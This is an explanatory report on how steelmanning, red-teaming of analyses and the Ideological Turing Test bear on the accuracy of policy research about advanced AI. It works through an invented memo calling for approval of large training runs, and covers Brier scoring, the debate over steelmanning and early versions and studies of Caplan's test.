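# Steelmanning, red-teaming and the Ideological Turing Test in policy research on advanced AI

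## What the methods are for and how accuracy is measured

Policy research is the study of what a government or other organisation could do about a problem and what would probably follow from each choice. Researchers usually write for someone who has to decide soon, on inconclusive evidence. Research on advanced AI is an extreme case, because the systems may not exist yet and experts disagree about what their consequences will be.

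Researchers have three well-known methods for dealing with that disagreement. Steelmanning means building the strongest version of an opposing argument and answering that version, even if no opponent has ever put it so well. The Ideological Turing Test (ITT) takes its name from Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In the ideological version a person tries to state a view they reject so that its holders accept the statement as one of their own. Red-teaming means assigning people to find what is wrong with an analysis, plan or forecast. (AI companies also use the word for attacks on a model that look for unsafe behaviour, which is a different activity.)

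Advice to use such methods is common. For example, the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends red-teaming the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models. Language models drafted most of the report, and staff then checked it. Whether such exercises make anyone's judgement more accurate is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than it looks.

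### What people disagree about in late 2026

One dispute is over the speed of AI progress. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described AI as advancing at a drastic pace since roughly the summer. Sarma and colleagues set out, without endorsing, the opposing view that bottlenecks will persist. On this view, a decade or more might separate systems that can do all AI research from systems far beyond human ability, because better algorithms get harder to find and hardware and data run short.

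People also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that superintelligent AI would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it with current methods. He said the median AI researcher in surveys sees about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people overrate the risk of an unstoppable takeover. He sees the biggest danger as a few organisations capturing AI and so controlling what everybody else reads and hears.

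People also disagree about what to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for slowing development enough to make it safe, but he considers stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. Senior Chinese researchers have rejected the idea of slowing down. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", and Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that the pace should depend on evidence and market forces. Technology companies also disagree among themselves. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some of their leaders resented the suggestion that they could not ensure safety on their own.

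*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from Lex Fridman's podcast, used several language models to sort the speakers' arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It found no significant disagreement on moral values. On existential risk, the speakers disagreed mostly about causation: how far people design the behaviour of a complex system and how far it emerges unplanned. One podcast is a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, better reasoning is more likely to help, because evidence can bear on a causal claim in a way that it often cannot on a clash of values.

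### An invented memo

It is easier to compare the methods if they all have the same target. Suppose, then, that an analyst at a think tank writes a memo to a legislature. She concludes that no AI training run above a stated size should start without outside approval. A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data, and its size is the amount of computing it takes. She gives four reasons:

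- Larger runs produce abilities that the developer did not foresee.
- A dangerous model can do harm inside the company, so a check at the point of release comes too late.
- Competing companies will not hold back by themselves.
- Outside assessors can tell, before a run starts, which runs to refuse.

The memo is fictional, but real proposals resemble it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists Amodei's proposals, including mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model and government power to block models that fail independent tests. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Congressman Greg Casar wants to go much further and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. The current US arrangement is far weaker than any of these. TVW reported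 in November that developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release.

Real people also dispute the analyst's reasons. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the policy writer Dean Ball and the physicist Max Tegmark discussed a ban on superintelligence. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed able to help overthrow the US government. If he is right, companies do hold back voluntarily, at least when deciding whether to release a model. Free Press Journal reported that at the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. His warning supports the analyst's worry about unforeseen abilities, but it also raises the question of how an outside assessor, who knows less than the developer, could identify the dangerous run before it starts.

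### How the methods might improve a judgement

The simplest way these methods help is by supplying arguments the analyst has missed. She may not have considered, for example, that a limit on the size of training runs gives developers a reason to get the same abilities out of smaller ones. Once she sees the point, she can change her memo or respond to the argument.

Steelmanning, an ITT or a red team might also counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who believes that large training runs are dangerous will tend to collect the runs that produced nasty surprises and pass over those that produced none. The problem is how she searches, and being told to argue the other side may lead her to look where she otherwise would not. It may not help if she treats the exercise as a chance to rehearse her rebuttals.

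The methods may instead help by making people's errors less alike, so that averaging their estimates improves accuracy. Suppose 40 training runs will exceed the memo's threshold next year. If two colleagues who have read the same things guess 25 and 30, their average of 27.5 is still much too low, because both guesses were too low. Averaging the guess of 25 with a sceptic's guess of 50 gives 37.5, which is closer than either. The sceptic doesn't have to be cleverer than the colleagues for this to work, because a guess that is too high partly cancels one that is too low.

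Finally, opponents may know facts that the analyst doesn't. An engineer who dislikes the memo may have seen how often the size of a training run changes after it has begun. An analyst who steelmans alone cannot account for facts she has never come across, however fair-minded she is.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a study of geopolitical forecasts from 1988 and 1997, distinguishes noise from private information, which call for different treatment. If forecasters share the same information and make random mistakes in turning it into numbers, Tetlock and colleagues expect plain averaging to be enough. If they hold different information, averaging wastes some of what they know. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two people each hold a separate piece of evidence that is four times as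 likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Each would update to about 31% alone, so their average would also be about 31%. But someone with both pieces, provided they are independent, should multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by four twice, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. The two people would have to exchange reasons to reach that figure.

### Understanding, agreeing and being right

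All of these methods are ways to improve accuracy, which is how close an estimate or probability comes to what turns out to be true. People can easily mistake two other results for accuracy.

The methods can serve two aims, understanding opponents and moving closer to their views, and achieving one doesn't guarantee the other. An analyst understands LeCun's position if she can state it in a way he would accept, or predict what he would say about a new case, even if she still thinks he is mistaken. Experimenters can measure movement by asking people for their estimates before and after a discussion. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, from 80,000 Hours, recounts a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity in which extensive debate brought little convergence between AI experts, who put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters (generalists with a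 record of accurate short-term forecasts), who put it at 0.38%.

Agreement does not guarantee truth. Suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether Congress will require approval for large training runs before the end of 2027. Ana gives it a probability of 0.7 and Ben 0.2. They talk for an hour, until each can put the other's case so well that the other has nothing to add. Ben has better stories about legislative gridlock, so Ana moves most of the way to his view, and they settle on 0.3. Congress then passes the law before the deadline. The conversation produced understanding and agreement, but it left both of them expecting the wrong outcome.

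### Calibration and the Brier score

A scoring rule measures how wrong a forecast was. The most common is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecast of 0.2 scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

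| | Ana before | Ben before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the law | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Score if it passes | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Score if it fails | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

When the law passes, the pair's average score worsens from 0.365 to 0.49. If it had failed, the same conversation would have improved their average from 0.265 to 0.09. How well they listened has no effect on which of these results they get.

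The score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that gave forecasters no reason to write down anything other than what they thought. His has that property, and the proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, the score she should expect is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

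She controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. If she believes the probability is 0.7, she should expect a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Calibration is a narrower idea. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a probability of 70% happen, about 20% of those to which she gives 20%, and so on. This is worth having, but it is not enough. Brier gives ten actual rain forecasts for occasions on three of which it rained. Anyone who had said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and no help at all in deciding when to carry an umbrella. That monotonous forecaster would have scored 0.42, against 0.19 for the real forecasts. (Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the scale in the table the figures are 0.21 and 0.095.)

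Telling skill from luck also takes a great many questions. In the mathematical model in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), even tournaments of 100 questions did not reliably reveal differences in long-term accuracy. Ana and Ben's single question therefore can't show which of them is the better forecaster.

### Forecasts about 2100

The memo's conclusion cannot have a Brier score, because it is a recommendation. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and still choose differently, since they face different constraints and weigh harms and benefits differently. The predictions behind the recommendation can be scored, but only once the outcome is known. A 1% forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 will score 0.0001 if there is no catastrophe and 0.98 if there is one. A 10% forecast will score 0.01 and 0.81 in the same two cases. Nobody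 can say today which outcome will occur, and if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the scores.

Long-range forecasts can be hard to score even after their dates have passed. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that old ones are often too imprecise to judge, and that checking even a precise one may require statistics nobody collects any longer. Where checks have been possible, the record is discouraging. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that Fye and coworkers counted about 38–39% of technology forecasts as successful up to ten years ahead and 14% beyond that.

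Researchers can check whether a long-range forecast is internally consistent without waiting for the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of nuclear war each year and treats the years as independent. The chance of at least one war in a century is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, so the forecaster would be mistaken to say 1% for the whole century. A consistent forecast can still be wrong if the annual estimate is wrong.

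Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, so one substitute is to score people on questions that resolve soon and trust the most accurate of them about 2100. This has some merit. Short-term questions show whether the events a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and they can test particular claims on which a long-range view rests, such as how much AI research AI systems will be doing. They can also reveal errors that forecasters share. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have since resolved. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress on four measures, giving the actual outcomes average probabilities of 9.7% and 24.6% respectively.

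The same data do not support the conclusion that the experts are right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risk by 2100. Results from other fields are mixed. In the geopolitical study, specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons up to 25 years ahead but not at forecasting border changes, though Tetlock and colleagues warn that their samples were small.

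More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. Those may be more informative, but only where the two sides expect different things by then. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control in the 2040s and someone who expects none at all can give identical answers to every question about 2030, and they would then get the same score under any scoring rule.

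## Steelmanning, or stating the strongest version of an opposing argument

A steelman is the strongest version of an opponent's argument. It is the opposite of a straw man, a weak version that a debater attacks in place of the real one. The word is recent, but the advice to steelman is much older, and people have meant rather different things by it.

### From Mill to the rationalist forums

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person who knows only his own side of a case knows little of that. If he can't refute the reasons on the other side, or has never heard them, he has no grounds for preferring his own opinion. Mill also thought people should hear those reasons from someone who believes them and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. In steelmanning, an analyst also has to understand the opposing reasons, but she can work out the strongest case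 for them without consulting anyone who believes them.

In the twentieth century, philosophers of language developed a "principle of charity" for a different purpose. Willard Van Orman Quine and Donald Davidson wanted to know how anyone could begin to interpret a speaker of a wholly unfamiliar language. As Katharina Stevens explains in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025), the interpreter cannot work out what the speaker means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about the world around him. If he makes the same sound whenever it starts to rain, the interpreter can guess that it means rain, but only because she assumes he has noticed the rain.

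Textbooks on critical thinking also use the name "charity" for the rule that when an argument could plausibly mean several things, the reader should take it in a stronger sense rather than a weaker one. Davidson's assumption doesn't help here, because the two sides disagree about the point at issue and neither can presume that the other is right about it. Theorists disagree about how far the rule goes. Stevens (2021), in *Charity for Moral Reasons?*, describes a strong version, usually credited to Michael Scriven, which requires the reader to find the strongest possible reading even if that takes a good deal of reworking. Trudy Govier's moderate version only requires the reader to assume that the arguer is trying to give good reasons for something she believes. *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (2025) similarly distinguishes maximal from sub-maximal principles and treats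 them all as practical rules for interpreting arguments. Steelmanning resembles the strong version, but a steelman, unlike a charitable reading, can be an argument that nobody meant.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised another set of rules, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. A critic should first restate an opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent wishes they had put it that way. The critic should then list points of agreement, especially the less obvious ones, and mention anything they have learned from the opponent before saying what is wrong. Rapoport's rules make the opponent the judge of the restatement, so they are closer to the Ideological Turing Test than to steelmanning, although people often quote them as a recipe for steelmanning.

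The word "steelmanning" spread on LessWrong, a forum whose members call themselves rationalists and often write about AI risk. In 2008 Steven Kaas wrote that people who want to produce truth, rather than be on the right side of a dispute, will fix their opponents' arguments for them. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, regards this as a description of steelmanning from before the term existed. By 2016 the term was familiar enough for Ozy Brennan to write a post called *Against Steelmanning*. A year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-risk researcher who founded the forum, was telling people to stop steelmanning.

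Steelmanning also differs from devil's advocacy. A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the favoured conclusion, whatever they believe. They can use any argument, including bad ones, and leave others to answer it. A steelmanner has to find the best opposing argument and answer it themselves.

### The procedure, worked on a critic of the memo

The method has five steps:

1. State the conclusion of the opposing argument.
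2. List its premises, including any that the critic left unsaid.
3. Replace each weak premise with the best one available.
4. Check that the conclusion still follows.
5. Answer the repaired argument.

Suppose that Daniel, who runs a small AI company, opposes the invented memo's call for outside approval and tells the legislature to leave training runs alone. He argues that a model harms nobody until a company releases it, that companies test their models before release, and that officials don't understand AI and would take forever. His unstated premise is that a rule isn't worth having if it delays harmless work and catches nothing dangerous. That premise needs no repair, so the analyst works on the other three.

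| Daniel's premise | What is wrong with it | The analyst's replacement | Would Daniel accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model harms nobody before release | Staff could misuse it inside the company, or thieves could steal it | Tests on a half-trained model reveal danger better than a forecast made before training starts | Probably |
| Companies test their models before release | A company with rivals close behind may test badly | Outside inspectors could run the tests at fixed points during training | No |
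| Officials don't understand AI and would take for ever | The legislature could hire experts | Even experts can't tell before a run which abilities it will produce | Yes, though he meant something else |

The replacements seriously weaken the memo, whose fourth reason was that outside assessors can tell which runs to refuse before they start. Xue Lan's warning at the Hong Kong forum had already cast doubt on that claim.

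At the fourth step, however, Daniel's conclusion no longer follows. The new premises favour inspecting runs while they are under way, but he wanted the legislature to leave them alone. The analyst has to settle for the weaker conclusion that the legislature should not require approval in advance.

She can answer that argument, but only by giving up part of her claim. Without predicting what a model will be able to do, an assessor can check before training whether the company is able to protect the model from theft and whether it has agreed to stop training if a test goes badly. So she improves the memo by replacing the claim that assessors can identify dangerous training runs with the narrower claim that they can identify companies that are not ready, and by adding inspections during training.

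The repaired argument stopped being Daniel's in the second row of the table. He could have accepted the first replacement, but the second brings in the kind of outside control he came to oppose. Stevens describes distortion similarly, saying that critics of charity worry an argument may change so much that the arguer would no longer recognise it as his own.

The loss in the third row is harder to notice, because Daniel would agree with the replacement. When he said that officials would take forever, he was thinking of his own business. He rents computers for fixed dates, and if approval comes three weeks late, he loses the booking and possibly the company. The analyst never learned this, because his complaint sounded to her like grumbling and she replaced it with something more respectable.

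### Bensinger's case against steelmanning, and two replies

Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, thinks steelmanning is useful on only a few occasions. *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) argues that people should spend most of an argument learning about the subject, trying to describe each other's beliefs and reasoning accurately, and looking for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change someone's mind. He thinks steelmanning tempts people to treat what someone believes, which is a question of fact, as a game in which they must share out the points fairly. He thinks it also makes mistakes harder to notice, because it replaces a mistaken belief with a better one. He would reserve steelmanning for brainstorming.

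He is more critical of the word "charity". Some people use it to mean finding out what a person really thinks, others use it to mean improving what the person said, and many add a demand to be nice. Saying "I'm steelmanning you" at least makes it clear that the speaker is improving the argument.

Bensinger quotes two people whose arguments others had steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, found that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky thought the technique suited positions that one has met only in garbled form. In his example, someone who knows quantum mechanics only from the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra should try to imagine what a cleverer person might mean by it. He thought that steelmanning someone one respects implies that they are no better a guide to their own view than Chopra is to physics. Yudkowsky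 did allow some uses in conversation, such as offering a steelman to show one's own assumptions. People can also reject someone's reason for a claim, grant the claim for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. The other person may well say no, because later steps in their thinking depend on the original reason.

Going by her steelman of Daniel's argument, the analyst would wrongly expect him to prefer inspections during training to approval beforehand. He would like inspections less, because every pause uses up hours he has paid for, whereas he could put up with an approval that was certain to arrive within a fortnight.

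Davis believes Bensinger has things backwards. He wants to know how the world is, and other people's beliefs interest him mostly as evidence about it. He admits that he couldn't pass for a believer in extrasensory perception, and doesn't mind, because he already has strong reasons to doubt it and little time. He would rather fix a flawed criticism of his ideas than rebut it, since a rebuttal teaches him nothing and the fixed version may expose a real weakness. He points out that programmers do this all the time when they accept a colleague's suggested change with a few corrections of their own, and that they have no special name for it. He also doesn't want critics to have to prove that they can state his view before they attack it, because he would then hear about fewer of his errors.

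JP Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, argues that the person doing the steelmanning decides which version of an argument is strongest. In his example, a friend notices that he is sad and tells him to get a dog, but he doesn't much like dogs, so a faithful account of how joyful they are wouldn't persuade him. The friend also mentioned that her dog lies next to her and makes the house feel less empty, and from this he concludes that he should get a cat. He compares a steelman to fan fiction and thinks people should say when they are offering one.

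Davis's advice serves the analyst well if the question is whether the memo's conclusion is true. The analyst found that one of her four reasons was wrong, and it makes no difference that Daniel never mentioned it. Bensinger would have little reason to object, since he wants people to argue about the subject itself and recommends steelmen for finding new ideas. Addison's standard is riskier, because an analyst who keeps whatever seems strongest to her will tend to keep what fits her existing assumptions. The rented computers did not fit this analyst's assumptions, but they matter to whether the rule is a good one, because the rule might drive small companies out of business while large ones that own their computers carry on. She would have learned this if she had followed Bensinger and asked Daniel what he meant.

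A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *steelmanning as an especially insidious form of strawmanning* claims that simulating the other side would be a waste of time if everyone knew it would vanish tomorrow. Daniel's case suggests otherwise, because other small companies would still be renting computers by the week if he retired tomorrow.

Steelmanning is the wrong way to find out why Daniel opposes the memo, and neither of its defenders really claims otherwise. Davis concedes that some people make an argument worse when they think they are improving it, and that they should then try stating the original. Addison advises people to focus on understanding during the conversation and to steelman afterwards, in private. He admits that he often skips the first part because it is harder, and that he might learn more if he didn't.

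One reader of Davis's post proposed using steelmanning for positions and the ITT for people. This is about right, except that people often know things that nobody has yet written into a position. Which skill should be called "normal" depends on how often someone needs to understand a particular person. A policy analyst needs to fairly often, because she has to know both whether the rule would work and whether Daniel and companies like his will fight it.

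### When a repair goes too far

The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey use the term "iron man" for an argument that somebody has made stronger than it was. In *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), they describe how one speaker offers an argument that nobody could defend and another replaces it with a defensible one, often in front of an audience. They don't condemn every such repair. For example, a teacher who restates a student's clumsy complaint about John Rawls as a recognised objection is showing the student how to do better.

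Their example of a harmful repair comes from a 2012 television interview. Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with the fact that Ronald Reagan had raised taxes during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger defended Cantor by pointing out that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. That is a much better point, but Cantor had not made it, and the blogger used it to accuse Stahl of dishonesty when she had her facts right.

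The analyst could do the same kind of damage without meaning to. Suppose her colleague replied to Daniel at the hearing that thieves can steal a model before its release, which is a fair answer to what he said. If the analyst then writes that Daniel's real concern was how unpredictable new abilities are, her colleague will seem to have attacked a straw man.

Aikin and Casey give four rough conditions under which an iron man is a fallacy:

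- The argument is clearly unlikely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Improving it and replying would take more time than there is, and other issues plainly matter more.
- A reply to this speaker would encourage more bad arguments.
- The repair makes earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man.

An analyst can avoid the last of these by presenting the repaired argument as her own. The first is hard to apply because it is often unclear whether an argument can succeed until somebody has tried to repair it. Daniel's remark about officials looked like the least promising thing he said, but it contained the most useful fact in his testimony. Still, an analyst with 300 public comments to read can't try to repair them all, so she might reasonably focus on those that would change her recommendation if they were right. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016),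 a later version of their work, uses the difference between good and bad repairs to mark the limits of open-mindedness as a virtue.

### Stevens's defence of charity

Stevens thinks that people who argue with each other have a moral duty to be charitable. Anyone who starts an argument invites the other person to exchange reasons as an equal. In her view, benefiting from that person's efforts to understand while making little effort in return is a humiliating kind of deception, and it can also do practical harm. She compares it to letting someone raise her hand in a vote and then not counting her. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and she accepts that it demands much less in a contest between well-matched opponents, who can each look after their own case. That exception doesn't cover Daniel, who has ten minutes in front of a committee and no policy staff.

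Stevens takes most seriously an objection from Govier, who warned that "with too much charity we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves." In *A New Approach to Charity*, Govier recalls raising a related worry with the philosopher Jonathan Adler, that people would come to treat someone's argument merely as a starting point for finding out what is true. Davis would presumably reply that this is what arguments are for. Stevens answers Govier by changing what charity requires. The interpreter should look for the reason as the arguer sees it and, where possible, show him the interpretation so that he can correct it.

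By 2025 Stevens had decided that this was not enough by itself. She now distinguishes two kinds of charity. Egocentric charity means looking for the reading that makes an argument strong by the interpreter's own standards, as the analyst did with Daniel's. Emic charity means trying to see why the argument seems strong to the person making it (anthropologists use "emic" for an account of a culture as its members see it). An interpreter who stops at emic charity treats the arguer as an object of study and never asks whether he is right. An analyst who learned about the rented computers and filed them under "worries of small firms" would have fully understood Daniel but not considered whether his argument was correct.

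Stevens therefore recommends combining the two, for instance by starting with emic charity. At the second of the five steps, before replacing any of Daniel's premises, the analyst would ask him what he meant and then ask herself whether his reason is also a reason for her. If she cares about competition among AI developers, it is, and she can add a deadline to the memo after which a run may go ahead without an answer. If his reason would count for her only after she changed it, she would have found an objection to something he believes.

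Stevens accepts that the combination would be too risky for many people to attempt with an extremist recruiter whose whole method is to immerse them in his view of the world until it replaces theirs. The chapter *Please Keep Your Charity out of My Agency* goes further in one respect, arguing that interpreting people charitably can be paternalistic and that the default should be to take what they say at face value. This default would have worked better than the steelman in Daniel's case, since he said officials would be slow and that was what he feared.

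### The missing experiment

Nobody in this dispute offers an experiment on whether steelmanning makes judgements more accurate. Bensinger, Davis and Addison argue from experience and examples, while Aikin, Casey and Stevens argue from cases and principles. In the psychological research that Stevens cites, people consider a decision fairer when they have had a say in it, and they react badly when they discover that the say was only for show. This is a good reason to listen to Daniel, but it has no bearing on whether the memo is right.

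Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could take forecasters who have given probabilities for events in the coming year and randomly assign half to write out and answer the strongest case against their own forecast. The other half would spend the same time reading more about the question, since an extra hour of thought may help however it is used. Everyone would then give a second probability, and a year later the researchers would compare the Brier scores. A third group could spend the hour questioning someone who disagrees with them, which would show how much people lose by building the opposing case alone. The steelmanners might not do better than the readers, because some who were right the first time could change their forecasts after writing a strong case for the other side.

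## The Ideological Turing Test, or stating a view so that its holders accept it

The analyst's steelman of Daniel's argument missed his real worry partly because only she had to approve it. In an Ideological Turing Test, the people who hold a view decide whether she has stated it properly. To imitate them well, she has to include their mistakes, such as any false belief about training runs that most opponents of the memo share.

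### Caplan's challenge to Krugman

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test on the website Econlib in June 2011. He was answering Paul Krugman, who had told an interviewer that liberals (people on the American left) can explain what a conservative would say because they listen, whereas conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, thought Krugman was congratulating himself, but he liked the idea that someone could check Krugman's claim.

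Caplan proposed joining five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers asking the questions. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman would. He accepted the economist Don Boudreaux's caveat that intellectuals should compete with intellectuals and entertainers with entertainers, and added that contestants should work in the same field.

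The first attempts were much looser. Within days Econlib (2011) linked to an essay in which the economist Brad DeLong posed as a follower of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, and to another in which Caplan posed as a conservative. Both men had signed their essays, so readers knew who was pretending. One reader complained that DeLong had attributed several claims to Nozick that he never made. Another thought Caplan sounded like a left-leaning American moderate.

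Caplan claimed that people who pass the test understand the opposing view, and that passing is "a genuine symptom of objectivity and wisdom". He also thought that a position is less likely to be right if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be right if learning to explain it leads nearly everyone to accept it, as he believed happens with free trade. He admitted that this was an imperfect guide.

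His reason for expecting to win is hard to reconcile with the second claim. He wrote that nobody could get a doctorate in economics from Princeton without learning the basics of Keynesian economics, but that it was easy to get one without learning how libertarians differ from conservatives. If so, libertarians would do better because of their assigned reading, and they could still be as biased as anyone else. Readers suggested similar advantages. A former socialist expected to pass easily as a socialist. A Jewish American was sure he could pass for a Christian far better than his Christian friends could pass for Jews, because members of a minority grow up surrounded by the majority's views.

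### Can an impostor pass by rote?

The economics blogger Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, doubted that passing the test shows understanding. He drew on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Smith thinks an ideology has a limited stock of questions and answers, so an impostor can memorise them. For example, he has no idea what Austrian-school economists mean by their axiom that humans act, but he could take an answer from the website of the Mises Institute, which promotes that school, and reword it until it sounded spontaneous. Judges might then prefer him to a real adherent who had memorised less.

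One reader replied that the same complaint applies to nearly every exam. Another said that mathematics professors avoid the problem by setting questions unlike the practice problems, though he doubted that this would work in every subject. It ought to work in politics, where judges can always ask about the latest news. This is a reason to prefer Caplan's chat room to a written statement, because an impostor who prepares a statement never faces an unexpected question.

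Smith's other example was the physicist Alan Sokal, who got a nonsense paper into a journal of cultural studies. According to a reader, the editors later said they printed the paper because a physicist had written it and would have rejected it from a humanities scholar. If that is true, Sokal failed the test, because the editors accepted him as an interesting outsider.

Smith also thought that real tests were impractical, because the contestants have to be anonymous and somebody other than the person taking the test has to certify that the genuine believers are genuine. In his experience, people mostly used the phrase as a taunt. In an example from Econlib (2014), Kevin Williamson of *National Review* wrote that the writer Michael Lind, who had not taken the test, was about as likely to pass as Williamson was to dance with the Bolshoi. But a reader told Smith that Leah Libresco did run the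 test, in a yearly contest between Catholics and atheists. This reader had the impression that weaker contestants give themselves away through gaps in knowledge, and well-informed ones only through emotion, emphasis and style. Smith later accepted Adam Gurri's defence of the spirit of the test, and said that people should go ahead if the hope of passing drives them to understand their opponents better.

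Williamson wanted a neutral panel to judge. This change matters because people outside a dispute may find a stereotype of one side more convincing than a real member of that side.

### Understanding as a goal in itself

In *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, the philosopher Michael Hannon uses the test only to check understanding. He argues against a common defence of democracy, which holds that public debate is valuable because it helps citizens find the truth. He doubts that it usually does, since there is a good deal of evidence that people become more extreme and more biased when they discuss politics. He thinks debate can still be worthwhile if it helps citizens see why an opponent's choices make sense to that opponent, even when nobody's beliefs become more accurate. In his view, such understanding should often take priority over reasoned argument.

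People still need a way to tell whether they have understood. Hannon suggests a "political Turing test" as a rough guide. A Democrat who says that people voted for Donald Trump because they are stupid would fail it, and so would a Republican who says that people voted for Hillary Clinton because they are elitists. TU Dresden's *Der politische Turing-Test* (2022) recommends the exercise for both measuring and improving people's ability to understand opposing positions.

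Hannon also gives two warnings. People who try to understand a view and fail may conclude that it makes no sense, when the fault lies in their own imagination. It is also hard to keep seeing the world as someone else does without starting to feel that they have a point, which is why he is uneasy about doing this with terrorists. If he is right, understanding may pull people towards agreement whether or not the other side deserves it.

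### Arguments about Brexit, vaccines and veganism

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) believed that *The Ideological Turing Test* was the first paper to turn Caplan's idea into a formal measure. Psychologists usually assess open-mindedness by questionnaire, for instance by asking whether people agree that changing one's mind is a sign of weakness. Few people will admit to having a closed mind, so Brand and colleagues wanted a score that people could raise only by understanding their opponents better.

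One study recruited 600 people in Britain through a website for paid research volunteers, 100 from each side of the disputes over Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that someone on the other side might. Participants did not have to make the best possible case, so this was not steelmanning.

Another 1,200 people, 200 from each side, then rated the arguments from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each rated 60 arguments, and every argument went to ten people on each side. The raters did not know which side an argument's author was on.

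Brand and colleagues used two rules to decide whether an imitation passed. Under the absolute rule, an imitation passes if someone who holds the view rates it 6 or 7, meaning that they agree or strongly agree. Under the relative rule, it passes if its rating is at least as high as the average rating that holders of the view gave to genuine arguments from their own side, rounded to the nearest whole number.

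Suppose a vegan, posing as a non-vegan, writes "I would miss cheese", and ten non-vegans rate this argument 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2. It passes with three of the ten under the absolute rule. Non-vegans in the study gave genuine non-vegan arguments an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, so the argument passes with seven under the relative rule. Suppose instead that a non-vegan posing as a vegan gets the same ten ratings from vegans. Vegans gave genuine vegan arguments an average of 6.00, so this imitation passes with only three raters under either rule.

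| Who wrote, and as whom | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Passed, absolute rule | Passed, relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Leavers as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |
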